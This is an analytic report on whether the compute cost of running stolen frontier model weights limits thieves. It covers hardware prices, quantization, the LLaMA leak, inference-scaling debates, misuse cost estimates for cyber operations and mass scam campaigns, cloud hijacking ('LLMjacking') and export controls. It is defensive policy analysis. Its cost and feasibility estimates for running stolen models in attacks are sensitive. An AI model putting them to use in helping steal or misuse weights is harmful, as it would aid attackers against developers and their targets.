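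- **Other development costs.** The $6ND$ formula does not cover failed experiments, salaries, data or the later stages of training. These make the developer's total bill larger and the thief's saving greater.

Even after the correction for efficiency, the thief gets a large amount of output for a tiny fraction of the training compute. The memory requirement is the more serious obstacle, because the thief cannot avoid it by using the model less.

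Running models nevertheless takes up most of the world's AI hardware, as Brundage points out, because companies like OpenAI serve so many people. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its compute allows. They suggest that the largest developers could use their greater compute for defence, by running more copies, or faster ones, than an attacker can. A thief who steals the weights gets the model's abilities but still lacks the data centres that let its owner use them on a huge scale.

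### Speeds people have measured

In March 2025 Awni Hannun, a machine learning researcher at Apple, reported running a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 at more than 20 tokens a second on a single Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, which Apple then sold for $9,499. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The machine's memory bandwidth of 819 GB per second gives a theoretical maximum of about 40 tokens a second, so the model ran at about half that speed. If the same ratio held for Mistral Large 4 on two of the current machines, it would write about 20 tokens a second.

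Hardware for running large models does not always get cheaper from one year to the next. The 2025 machine cost less than half as much as the current one with the same amount of memory. Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* found that the price of the 256 GB version rose more than 50 percent, from $7,499 to $11,299, and attributed the increase largely to memory prices and Apple's markups.

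Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* tests a $12,300 version of the new Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory, chosen partly to run large open models such as GLM-5.3-Flash. It also compares the Mac with a $10,000 NVIDIA-based desktop, using a model with 27 billion parameters. The Mac has more than four times the bandwidth, but it finished a set of agent tasks only about twice as fast. Most of the work in that test was reading input, which depends on arithmetic speed. A defender who estimated the barrier from bandwidth alone would have overestimated the Mac's advantage.

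Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis* describes more than a month of tests on a similar machine, priced at €16,329. The tests covered seven models and included uninterrupted eight-hour sessions. The reviewer attributes most of the interesting results to the same difference between reading and writing. The eight-hour sessions also show that a desktop machine can run a model for long periods outside a data centre.

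Software can add to the hardware barrier, because someone with enough hardware may still need considerable skill, or a better program, to make a model useful. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested the 27-billion-parameter model on a powerful graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The weights took up only about 17 GB at 4 bits, but with very long inputs, the model took about 30 minutes to produce its first token. The reviewers concluded that the popular program they were using was wrong for that card.

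Developers and software projects publish which hardware is sufficient to run a model on a single server. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists one server of H200 or B200 accelerators for the model's 8-bit version and one server of older H100s or A100s for the 4-bit version. Halving the precision therefore lets the model run on older hardware, which is easier to obtain. These are recommendations and do not include measured speeds.

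### What quantization costs in quality

Quantization lowers the memory and bandwidth a thief needs, so the estimate depends heavily on how it affects the model's quality. NVIDIA explains the difficulty of preserving quality in its own 4-bit format, which has only eight non-negative values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of weights shares a multiplier that scales these values to fit.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.6. A multiplier of 0.1 turns the available values into 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, so a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.2, which is a fairly small error. If the block also contains a single weight of 6, the multiplier has to be 1. The nearest available value to 0.24 is then 0, so that weight no longer has any effect in the model.

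Developers reduce this damage by choosing the multipliers carefully and leaving the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. NVIDIA did both with Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters. The model shrank from 1,121 GB to 352 GB, a factor of 3.2 rather than the factor of 4 expected when going from 16 bits to 4. NVIDIA claims the smaller version matches the original on nearly every benchmark, but it sells chips designed for this format and so has an interest in the result.

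The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 3, however, performed worse than the 8-bit version on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens, according to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The developers recommend 8 bits for such inputs. A benchmark of short questions would miss this drop in performance.

Weights can be compressed further. Lautier reports that the company Unsloth has published versions of Mistral Large 4 at nominally 2 bits, which take 302 to 378 GB, and at 1 bit, which take 233 GB. Each would fit on a single 512 GB workstation, and the 2-bit versions could in theory generate 64 to 80 tokens a second. But Lautier found no public measurement of how much quality they lose.

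Running the model costs at least about $22,300 if a 2-bit version is good enough, and about $44,600 if it is not. A developer can find out for its own model by compressing it to different sizes and testing which dangerous abilities remain. Without such a test, it is safer to assume that a thief can use the smallest version anyone has managed to run.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The leak of Meta's LLaMA models, one of the cases RAND counted, shows how quickly people can reduce the hardware a model needs. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone made the files public.

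At 16 bits per weight, the largest model took up 130 GB, more than any single accelerator of the time could hold. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest model on an ordinary laptop at 4 bits per weight. Within days, hobbyists had that model running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a credit card. The Raspberry Pi took around ten seconds to produce each token. At 4 bits, the largest model's weights needed only about 33 GB, which fits in the memory of an expensive laptop.

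A defender who estimated the memory requirement in February from the 16-bit files would have had a figure four times too high within three weeks. At 4 bits, the weights of the 13-billion-parameter model took less than 7 GB, and Meta had reported that this model outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

LLaMA was an unusually easy case because Meta had designed the models to be small and had published their architecture and the code to run them, which Gerganov could start from. Someone who stole a closed model might have neither the architecture nor the code, and would then have to reconstruct the architecture and write working software before the hardware estimates applied.

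## Comparing what a misuse needs with what each attacker can get

Two linked workstations costing $44,600 would run a model the size of Mistral Large 4 at about 20 tokens a second. A server costing several hundred thousand dollars could generate up to 49,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous requests. Whether either machine is enough depends on how many tokens the thief's plan requires. People who write about stolen weights disagree largely because they have different plans in mind.

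### The dispute over running costs

Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, interviewed Nevo, whose team at RAND had written the study on securing weights. Nevo called the compute needed to run a stolen model "negligible", comparing the study's price for inference with the cost of training. His main worry was that someone would use a model to do something terrible, and such a person loses little when the developer releases a better model a few months later.

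Soon afterwards OpenAI announced o1 and o3, models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Spending more compute on each question, which researchers call inference scaling, made the answers better but also expensive. At o3's highest setting, a single puzzle could cost about $3,000. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, concluded that this would make stolen weights less dangerous. Terrorists would struggle to find the money or equipment to get much output from them. If one state stole a model from another, whichever had more chips and power could still get more out of it. But the post also said that a model that gets its ability from long reasoning can be smaller, which makes it easier to steal.

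The writer Gwern replied below the post that the high cost might not last. A developer can let a model search at length for good answers and then train the next model on them, which then finds similar answers with much less searching. Gwern wrote that a running cost 1,000 times the usual one could fall to 100 times, then to 10 times, and eventually below the usual cost. Someone who steals the later model benefits from the earlier searching without paying for it.

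The philosopher Toby Ord made a more careful case for the compute barrier in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He considered a future in which developers stop increasing training compute and instead use 100 times more compute whenever a model runs. Theft would then save little, because the thief would still have to pay for inference, the largest cost of operating a model at scale. But Ord made an exception for a thief who wants very good results on a few tasks, such as finding information needed for chemical or biological weapons. Inference scaling could increase the risk from such a thief, who could pay for more computation to get the required performance from a wider range of models.

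Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the future for people who obtain weights would be "bring your own compute". He suggested that anyone with enough compute to make stolen weights truly powerful could have trained their own model, though he was unsure how this would work out.

The amount of compute that theft saves depends on how much the thief intends to use the model. If $T$ is the compute used for training and $I$ is the compute the thief will use for inference, then

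$$\text{share of compute avoided by stealing} = \frac{T}{T + I}$$

If $I$ is 99 times $T$, stealing the model saves only 1 percent of the total compute. A company serving hundreds of millions of people may have roughly that ratio. A thief with one target may need less than a ten-thousandth of $T$ to run the model, so stealing it saves nearly all the compute. Nevo and Ord can both be right, because Nevo had the single misuse in mind and Ord's main argument is about large-scale use.

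Ord's scenario also assumes that better results come mainly from compute at the time of use and only slightly from better weights. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this kind of scaling at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave six models from three successive generations much larger token budgets than usual and added AISI's existing data on cyber tasks. Newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, and solved them more reliably. The oldest model tested on a simulated network attack stopped making progress before it ran out of tokens. Someone with plenty of compute and an old model therefore still has a reason to steal a new one.

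Their results partly support Gwern's prediction. On four of the six task sets they analysed, including the cyber tasks, newer models used fewer output tokens on the problems they could solve. The number did not clearly fall for advanced mathematics or expert academic questions.

### Token prices in 2026

Nevo relied on a price of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a more recent figure from network tests, in which a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or $0.85 per million. The token count includes what the model reads as well as what it writes. Providers usually charge much less for text that a model has already processed and has to read again, which probably explains the low average. The same run cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and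 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Tokens have become cheaper since Nevo spoke, but a task can now use far more of them. At the price he cited, a 1,000-token answer would cost half a cent and a 100-million-token run would cost $500.

The estimates below use a range of $0.85 to $5 per million tokens, though the most expensive models can cost more than $5 per million for output tokens alone. A thief running the model on private hardware would not pay these prices, but they give a rough idea of what the computing is worth.

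### A few expert answers

Suppose a thief wants a stolen model to answer difficult technical questions that the developer's service would refuse. The closest published measurement comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Evaluators typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit to 5 million, the average score rose by about 12 percentage points. But on a set of clinical questions, tokens beyond the usual 16,000 made almost no difference.

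A hundred questions at 64,000 tokens each would take 6.4 million tokens, worth $5 to $32. At the limit of 5 million tokens each, they would take 500 million tokens, worth $425 to $2,500. The two workstations could write 64,000 tokens in a little under an hour. A 5-million-token attempt would take them ten hours to three days, depending on how many of the tokens the model has to write rather than only read.

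A small group could afford these costs, so the LessWrong post's reassurance about terrorists does not hold for this use. A more serious obstacle is that the thief may not be able to recognise the right answer. In these tests, models could submit many answers to each question, and McFadyen and colleagues counted it as solved if any answer was correct. The larger budget added about 15 points when the model was told after each attempt whether it was right, but only 8 when it was not. A thief who can neither check an answer nor test it safely would therefore gain less from a larger budget than the scores suggest.

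### One cyber operation

AISI built a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, to measure whether a model can carry out a long attack without human help. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

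A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no model had finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Because attempts can fail, the cost of a success is higher than the cost of an attempt. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, proposed dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. That comes to

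$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

AISI published no price for the Mythos Preview runs. If each cost $425, five times as much as an Opus run, a success would cost about $1,400 at a success rate of three in ten and $700 at six in ten. Smaller tasks, which test one skill at a time, cost AISI about $10 per attempt on average and at most $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens.

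A thief with two workstations could do this too, but slowly. Suppose the stolen model is the size of Mistral Large 4, and each attempt requires it to read 90 million tokens and write 10 million. One attempt would take about eight days, two for reading and six for writing. With a success rate of three in ten, the thief would wait nearly four weeks on average for one success. Saving the results of earlier reading would shorten this, and a larger model would lengthen it. A delay of weeks matters if the developer has noticed the theft and can warn likely targets, or if someone fixes the weakness the attack depends on.

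Restricting a thief's compute lowers the chance of success gradually. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 50 million to 100 million tokens helped about as much as going from 5 million to 10 million. A thief with a tenth of another attacker's compute is a little more than three doublings behind. That gap could be decisive on a very hard task but hardly matter on an easy one.

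The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. No defenders responded to the attack, the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. An attack on a well-defended company might take many more tokens, or might fail whatever the budget. The prices above therefore apply to attacks on small, poorly defended networks.

The figures may also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

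Attackers can also download a fairly capable model without stealing anything. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got about as far through the network as Claude Opus 4.5 and then stalled. AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. In AISI's test, then, theft could give an attacker a model that sometimes finishes instead of one that stalls partway.

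### A mass campaign

Other misuses depend on quantity, such as sending false stories or fraudulent messages to huge numbers of people. Puri estimated the compute for several such campaigns, including botnets that spread disinformation, fraud using cloned voices, and targeted scam emails. He took their scale from historical cases, such as automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum, and broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio. He then measured the compute needed to generate each piece on a V100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2017.

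Even by his highest estimates, no campaign he studied needed as many as ten V100s, which he found a buyer could get on eBay for thousands of dollars. All his estimates used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he acknowledged that nobody had fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns. But he cited an experiment in which an open model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models.

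A thief with a frontier model would need more hardware for the same volume. Suppose the campaign sends a tailored message to each of a million people, and the model reads 2,000 tokens of background and writes 500 for each message. The total is 2.5 billion tokens, worth about $2,100 to $12,500. One eight-accelerator server could do the work in roughly eight hours, but the two workstations, handling one message at a time, would need more than nine months just to write the messages.

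The compute barrier therefore makes it hard for someone with a small budget to run this campaign with a stolen frontier model. But it would prevent little harm, because the same person could use a small open model on the same workstations, or on older and cheaper chips. The barrier matters here only if a frontier model is much more persuasive, or much better at holding long conversations with victims, than models anyone can download.

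### Speeding up a state's AI research

A state might steal a model to do AI research, which could take an enormous number of tokens. AISI compared how long a human expert takes on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks with how many tokens a model uses. According to The Decoder's summary, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week.

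Suppose a state wants the equivalent of 1,000 researchers working for a year, and each researcher's week of work takes 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. The total is 52 trillion to 520 trillion tokens, worth between $44 million and $2.6 billion. With a model the size of Mistral Large 4, the work would occupy about 36 of the eight-accelerator servers at the lower token count and 360 at the higher one.

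The total would be smaller if the state could divide the research into short tasks. Token use rises much faster than task length, so forty separate one-hour tasks might take only tens or hundreds of millions of tokens. But research is hard to divide this way because later steps depend on earlier findings.

The table compares the four uses, assuming that the developer trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes as much arithmetic as running it on 60 trillion. The estimate for the cyber operation allows for ten attempts.

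| Use | Tokens | Value of the computing | Compute avoided by stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 expert answers at the largest budget | 500 million | $425 to $2,500 | over 99.99% |
| One cyber operation | 1 billion | $850 to $5,000 | over 99.99% |
| Tailored messages to a million people | 2.5 billion | $2,100 to $12,500 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 AI researchers for a year | 52 to 520 trillion | $44 million to $2.6 billion | 10% to 54% |

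The compute needed for the first three uses can fairly be called "negligible", at least for a thief who can get time on suitable hardware. Only the last use fits Ord's argument that inference could take as much compute as training, or more. Even for that use, a state that steals the weights might avoid up to half the compute and all the failed experiments that preceded the successful training run.

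Running a stolen model would also use chips needed for the experiments it was meant to design. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a podcast interview from around the end of 2024, the RAND researcher Lennart Heim described stealing weights as a way to avoid needing the tens of thousands of chips used for training. But he thought a shortage of compute would still hold back research overall, because a developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. He said a developer with ten times as much compute as a competitor in effect has ten times as many AI agents working for it.

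An unreleased model may be worth the most to a state. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes its developer's research five times as fast, and argues that a country that stole it could speed up its own research as much and possibly overtake the leader. The full gain seems unlikely for a country with far fewer chips, since it would have to run both the model and its experiments on them. Still, even a twofold gain would matter a great deal in a close race. Defenders should compare the thief's progress with what it would have been without the theft, as well as with the owner's progress.

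### Selling access to a stolen model

Banerjee thinks a thief could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model. He thinks even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the developer had been withholding the stolen model, it could release the model and undercut the thief.

His conclusion is clearly right for somebody with two workstations. Running continuously for three years at 20 tokens a second, the pair would produce about 1.9 billion tokens. The hardware would cost almost $24 per million tokens, more than ten times the $2.10 Mistral charges for Large 4.

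By contrast, the hardware cost of a $400,000 server running at half its theoretical speed would be about $0.17 per million tokens over three years. That is well below Mistral's price, but only if customers keep the server fully occupied. If they used only 5 percent of its capacity, the cost would rise to about $3.50. Few businesses would knowingly buy from a supplier of stolen software, and the supplier's address would be easy to find. The thief's difficulty in finding customers therefore supports Banerjee's conclusion more than the price of hardware does.

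Criminals are a more plausible market, since they already buy hijacked access to legitimate models. They might pay extra for a model that refuses nothing and whose operator keeps no records that the police could obtain. The thief would not have to match OpenAI's price, because OpenAI does not sell that service.

### Buying, renting and hijacking hardware

A thief who buys hardware can use it in private for as long as necessary. Two workstations are enough for expert questions and slow attempts at cyberattacks, and anyone with the money can buy them in a shop. An eight-accelerator server is harder to buy because it costs far more and comes from a few suppliers who may ask who the customer is.

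Renting avoids most of the expense. At an assumed $5 an hour per accelerator, an eight-accelerator server costs $40 an hour, or $960 a day. If the stolen model wrote 200 tokens a second, about a tenth of the theoretical maximum, a cyber attempt that used 100 million tokens, 10 million of them output, would take about 14 hours and cost $560. A hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters would need five such servers, at $4,800 a day. Rents vary with the provider and contract length, but even at three times this price a small criminal group could afford several days.

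An attacker who rents chips may lose access if the cloud provider discovers who they are. Heim told ChinaTalk that American cloud providers could help by verifying customers' identities, under what the financial industry calls "know your customer" rules. But he said a regulator has to learn where the chips are and what people are doing with them, as well as who is using them. A provider that knows its customer's name cannot always tell which model the customer is running. Ord also thought customer checks might give authorities some control, as long as they know where the chips are.

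In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train certain large models. Identity checks could deter a thief who has no convincing false identity. The reporting requirement covers only training, so it would miss someone who only runs a finished model. A provider could look for customers who load very large weight files, but companies legally do this every day with open-weight models.

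Limiting how much compute a customer can rent would not help much either. Puri estimated the compute needed for some ordinary academic and business jobs, including predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation systems. Each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns he studied, so a limit low enough to stop those campaigns would also stop a great deal of legitimate work.

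Customer checks don't stop a thief who hijacks a legitimate customer's account. LLMjacking has cost some victims $100,000 in a single day, enough to rent a server at $40 an hour for more than 100 days. The victim will probably notice a bill of that size, but a single 14-hour attempt would add only a few hundred dollars. Cloud companies can still detect hijacked accounts, and a thief who depends on them has to move several hundred gigabytes of weights each time one closes. The method therefore suits short jobs better than long campaigns.

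### State computing centres and export controls

Governments with large computing centres have enough compute for any of the four uses. The US has tried to limit China's supply of AI chips through export controls since 2022. Heim said in the ChinaTalk interview that the original limits let NVIDIA design chips for the Chinese market that were about as effective as the restricted ones. The US took a year to close this gap, and by then Chinese companies had bought many of the new chips. The developer DeepSeek had also reportedly acquired 20,000 A100s, an older NVIDIA accelerator, before the rules became stricter.

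That stock, one company's reported holding of a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2020, would be ample for a large research programme. An A100 has about a quarter of a B200's memory bandwidth, so 20,000 of them could produce roughly as many tokens as 625 of the servers described above. Running a model the size of Mistral Large 4, they could do the work of 1,700 to 17,000 researchers under the earlier assumptions.

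Heim did not expect the controls to immediately affect systems that needed only about 20,000 chips. He thought they would matter more later, as training grew and as more people and AI agents used the models. By late 2024 the rules also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI accelerators. Heim noted that running models depends on this memory more than training does, so restricting it may hamper someone who wants to run a stolen model on a large scale.

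China can get around the controls in several ways. Heim said that smuggling continued, though smugglers found it hard to deliver large volumes. The Chinese company Huawei appears to have obtained AI chips made on one of the most advanced Taiwanese production lines, which US rules barred it from using. A Chinese organisation could also rent chips in another country, or set up a data centre abroad under a shell company, since the chips' location makes little difference to users.

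It is hard to say how scarce chips were in China even then. Heim acknowledged that there was no solid evidence on whether the country could meet its own demand. Chris Miller, a chip industry historian in the same conversation, pointed out that renting an accelerator reportedly cost less in China than in the US. That could mean China had plenty of chips, or that few companies there wanted them.

US policy has changed repeatedly since that interview. In May 2025 the government announced that it would scrap a rule, issued four months earlier, that would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world. In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 accelerators to approved customers in China. A defender can't determine from either announcement how many chips reached a particular buyer or what the rules will be next year. A developer that cites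 export controls to get credit for the compute barrier would be relying on a policy that it does not set and that can change within months.

Export controls limit how many chips a state can get, so they can slow a state that wants the equivalent of 100,000 researchers. They could not affect a plan that needs only eight accelerators for a day. For the same reason, the LessWrong post's argument that the state with the most chips wins applies to a long competition in research or industry, but not to a single attack, for which the weaker state already has more than enough compute.

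### When the thief passes the weights on

All these comparisons assume that whoever steals the weights also runs them. A thief who owns only a laptop can sell the file to a state, trade it to a criminal group with access to servers, or publish it. The barrier then protects only as well as it does against the best-equipped recipient. With the same file, the two workstations could generate about 1.7 million tokens a day, and the 20,000 A100s more than 2 trillion.

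Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model's weights, although he doubts that their financial value is that high. A buyer with few chips could not profit from selling access to the model, and the weights are worth less if free models are only a few months behind. He expects only countries competing to build the most advanced AI to be interested. Those countries are also the most likely to have the chips to run the model, so the compute barrier tends to be weak for whoever buys the weights.

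Publishing stolen weights would give them to everyone at once. Banerjee thinks that activists who believe AI should be open might do this, but that a state probably would not, because it would reveal the theft and damage relations with the victim's government. A developer could train its model in advance to give a particular response to a secret phrase, and later use the phrase to confirm that a published model was its own, but this would not make anyone delete it.

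Once a thief publishes stolen weights, people who lack the skill to steal the model can run it on their own hardware, so the thief doesn't need any. Volunteers can write software for the model and compress it, as they did within weeks of the LLaMA leak. Someone with spare servers can also let people without suitable hardware use the model over the internet.

A developer could reasonably conclude that a lone intruder couldn't run its largest model, but the intruder could still cause harm by selling the weights to someone who can. To count the compute barrier against that intruder, the developer would need some reason to think the weights would go no further. That is hard to show, because someone who sells one copy of the weights can still sell more.

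## Projecting how fast hardware and software lower the compute barrier

A thief who cannot afford to run a stolen model can keep the file and wait for costs to fall. Published estimates of the decline range from about 7 percent to a factor of 900 per year. Much of this gap exists because some researchers tracked the cost of running one particular model, while others tracked the cost of reaching a particular level of ability with whichever model was cheapest at the time.

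### The same weights or the same ability

The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell about 300-fold in 21 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists GPT-4's price in March 2023 as $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4 got about a third of the questions right. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 got just over half of them right and cost $0.12 per million tokens.

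Someone who had stolen GPT-4's weights would have gained very little from that fall. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed, and Phi 4 at 15 billion. At 4 bits per weight, GPT-4 would need 900 GB of fast memory and Phi 4 about 7.5 GB. The price fell because a much smaller model had caught up, while GPT-4 itself was as large as ever. On the other hand, the thief could have downloaded Phi 4 for free and no longer needed GPT-4 for science questions. (Phi 4 was still slightly behind on a ranking based on users' preferences, so it had not caught up in everything.)

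A defender therefore needs to know how fast the cost of running fixed weights is falling, to estimate when a thief could afford to use a stolen copy. The defender also needs the rate for a fixed level of ability, because as that cost falls, the thief will eventually be able to get the same ability without the stolen copy.

### What makes the same weights cheaper to run

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an Epoch AI estimate that chip performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the cost of a fixed amount of computing halves every 2.6 years. Pilz and colleagues cite a somewhat faster estimate for chips used in machine learning, with performance per dollar doubling about every two years.

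Memory capacity has improved more slowly, and it determines whether a large model will run at all. Between NVIDIA's top gaming cards of 2022 and 2025, memory rose from 24 to 32 GB, bandwidth from 1,008 to 1,790 GB per second, and the price from about $1,600 to $2,000, according to CraftRigs, a hobbyist hardware site. At official prices, the newer card offers 42 percent more bandwidth per dollar but only 7 percent more memory, and buyers often paid more than the official price for it. Data-centre chips have followed a similar pattern. A B200 has about four times the bandwidth of an A100 from 2020, but a little over twice the memory.

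Better software lets the same chips produce more tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the total 8-bit arithmetic its chips could perform grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose about 1.8-fold. Some of that gain probably came from chips with faster memory rather than from software.

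Quantization can lower the compute barrier in only a few large steps. A thief with 16-bit weights can halve the file size at most four times, which leaves 1 bit per weight, and the model gets worse along the way. A developer whose estimate already assumes the smallest usable version should not count this gain again as a yearly trend.

Posted prices suggest an even slower fall, but they are a poor guide to what a thief with private hardware would pay, because sellers often leave an old model's price alone while their own costs fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 prices and followed each model's own price from January 2025 to July 2026. On average, the price of the same model fell by about 7 percent a year, a rate that would halve it in about ten years.

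### What makes the same ability cheaper

Cheaper chips and better software reduce the cost of running every model, including newer ones that match the stolen one. So if someone offers a comparable model, the cost of getting a given level of ability should fall at least as fast as the cost of running a fixed set of weights. In practice it falls faster, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer parameters.

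Epoch AI tracked the token price of the cheapest model that could match an earlier model's performance on six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the performance level chosen. The price of matching GPT-4's score on science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was less sure that they would continue.

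Token prices can exaggerate the fall in cost, since newer models often use more tokens per question by writing long chains of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a whole benchmark. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to November 2025. The estimated factors were 5.3 for science questions, 11.7 for competition mathematics and 4.7 for software engineering. The software engineering estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its 90 percent confidence interval is wide enough to include a rise in cost.

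Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Competition among companies that run open-weight models leaves little room for markups, so their prices should follow technical costs more closely. For the best-value open models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year in science and 4.7 in mathematics. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a decline by a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and more efficient model designs.

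Gundlach and colleagues' hardware correction is slightly too large. They treated the 30 percent gain in performance per dollar as a 30 percent fall in cost, but it lowers cost by only 23 percent. Correcting this would raise their algorithmic figure for science from 3.2 to about 3.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also gives about 1.3 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, but it takes both figures from Gundlach and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence.

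The rate also depends on the level of ability, which a single average hides. Costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of science scores, but only 1.7 for the lowest. A stolen frontier model would start in the highest band, where competitors' costs have fallen fastest.

More recent estimates disagree. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Zhu attributes a similar figure to Emberson and Roodman, who estimated the cost of completing tasks across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets since 2023. Zhu's own index adjusts token prices for the ability of all the models on sale, not only the cheapest at each level. It falls by about 40 percent a year, but did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also found no clear decline in the price per completed task, though the data on tasks were limited.

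Some past cuts in token prices may not have reflected lower costs. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that providers with spare capacity have sold tokens below their marginal cost to win customers. A thief who buys hardware to run stolen weights doesn't benefit from that subsidy.

If a cost falls by a factor of $k$ each year, the time it takes to halve is

$$\text{halving time in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln k}$$

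For $k = 5$ this gives 5.2 months, and for $k = 10$ it gives 3.6 months. The table compares these rates with the decay of the caesium that keeps old spent fuel self-protecting.

| What falls | Rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from caesium-137 | 2.3% a year | 30.1 years |
| Posted price of the same model | 7% a year | 10 years |
| Cost of a fixed amount of computing | 1.3 times a year | 2.6 years |
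| Posted token price, adjusted for ability | 40% a year | 16 months |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score | 5 to 10 times a year | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| Price of AI, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 13 times a year | 3.2 months |
| Token price at a fixed score, to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times a year | 3.8 to 1.2 months |

Even at the hardware rate alone, the compute barrier fades more than ten times as fast as the radiation, and far less predictably.

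### How soon free models catch up

A lower price for the same ability helps a thief only if the cheaper model will do what the thief wants. Open-weight models are therefore a closer substitute for stolen weights than cheap closed models, whose owners can refuse dangerous requests.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, so the gap has not been closing. The gap is wider for cyber tasks. In October 2026, the best open model matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, a lag close to the four to seven months that AISI reported.

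An open model may still need an expensive server, so Epoch AI also looked at open models that can run on one top gaming card costing less than $2,500. In 2025 these models matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 75 percent for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. EXAONE's weights take up about 16 GB at 4 bits, half the card's memory. But Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

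Model sizes show the same trend. Puri examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the number of parameters needed to average 35 percent across six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. The best model on that leaderboard scored 52 percent, so this is weak evidence about frontier abilities.

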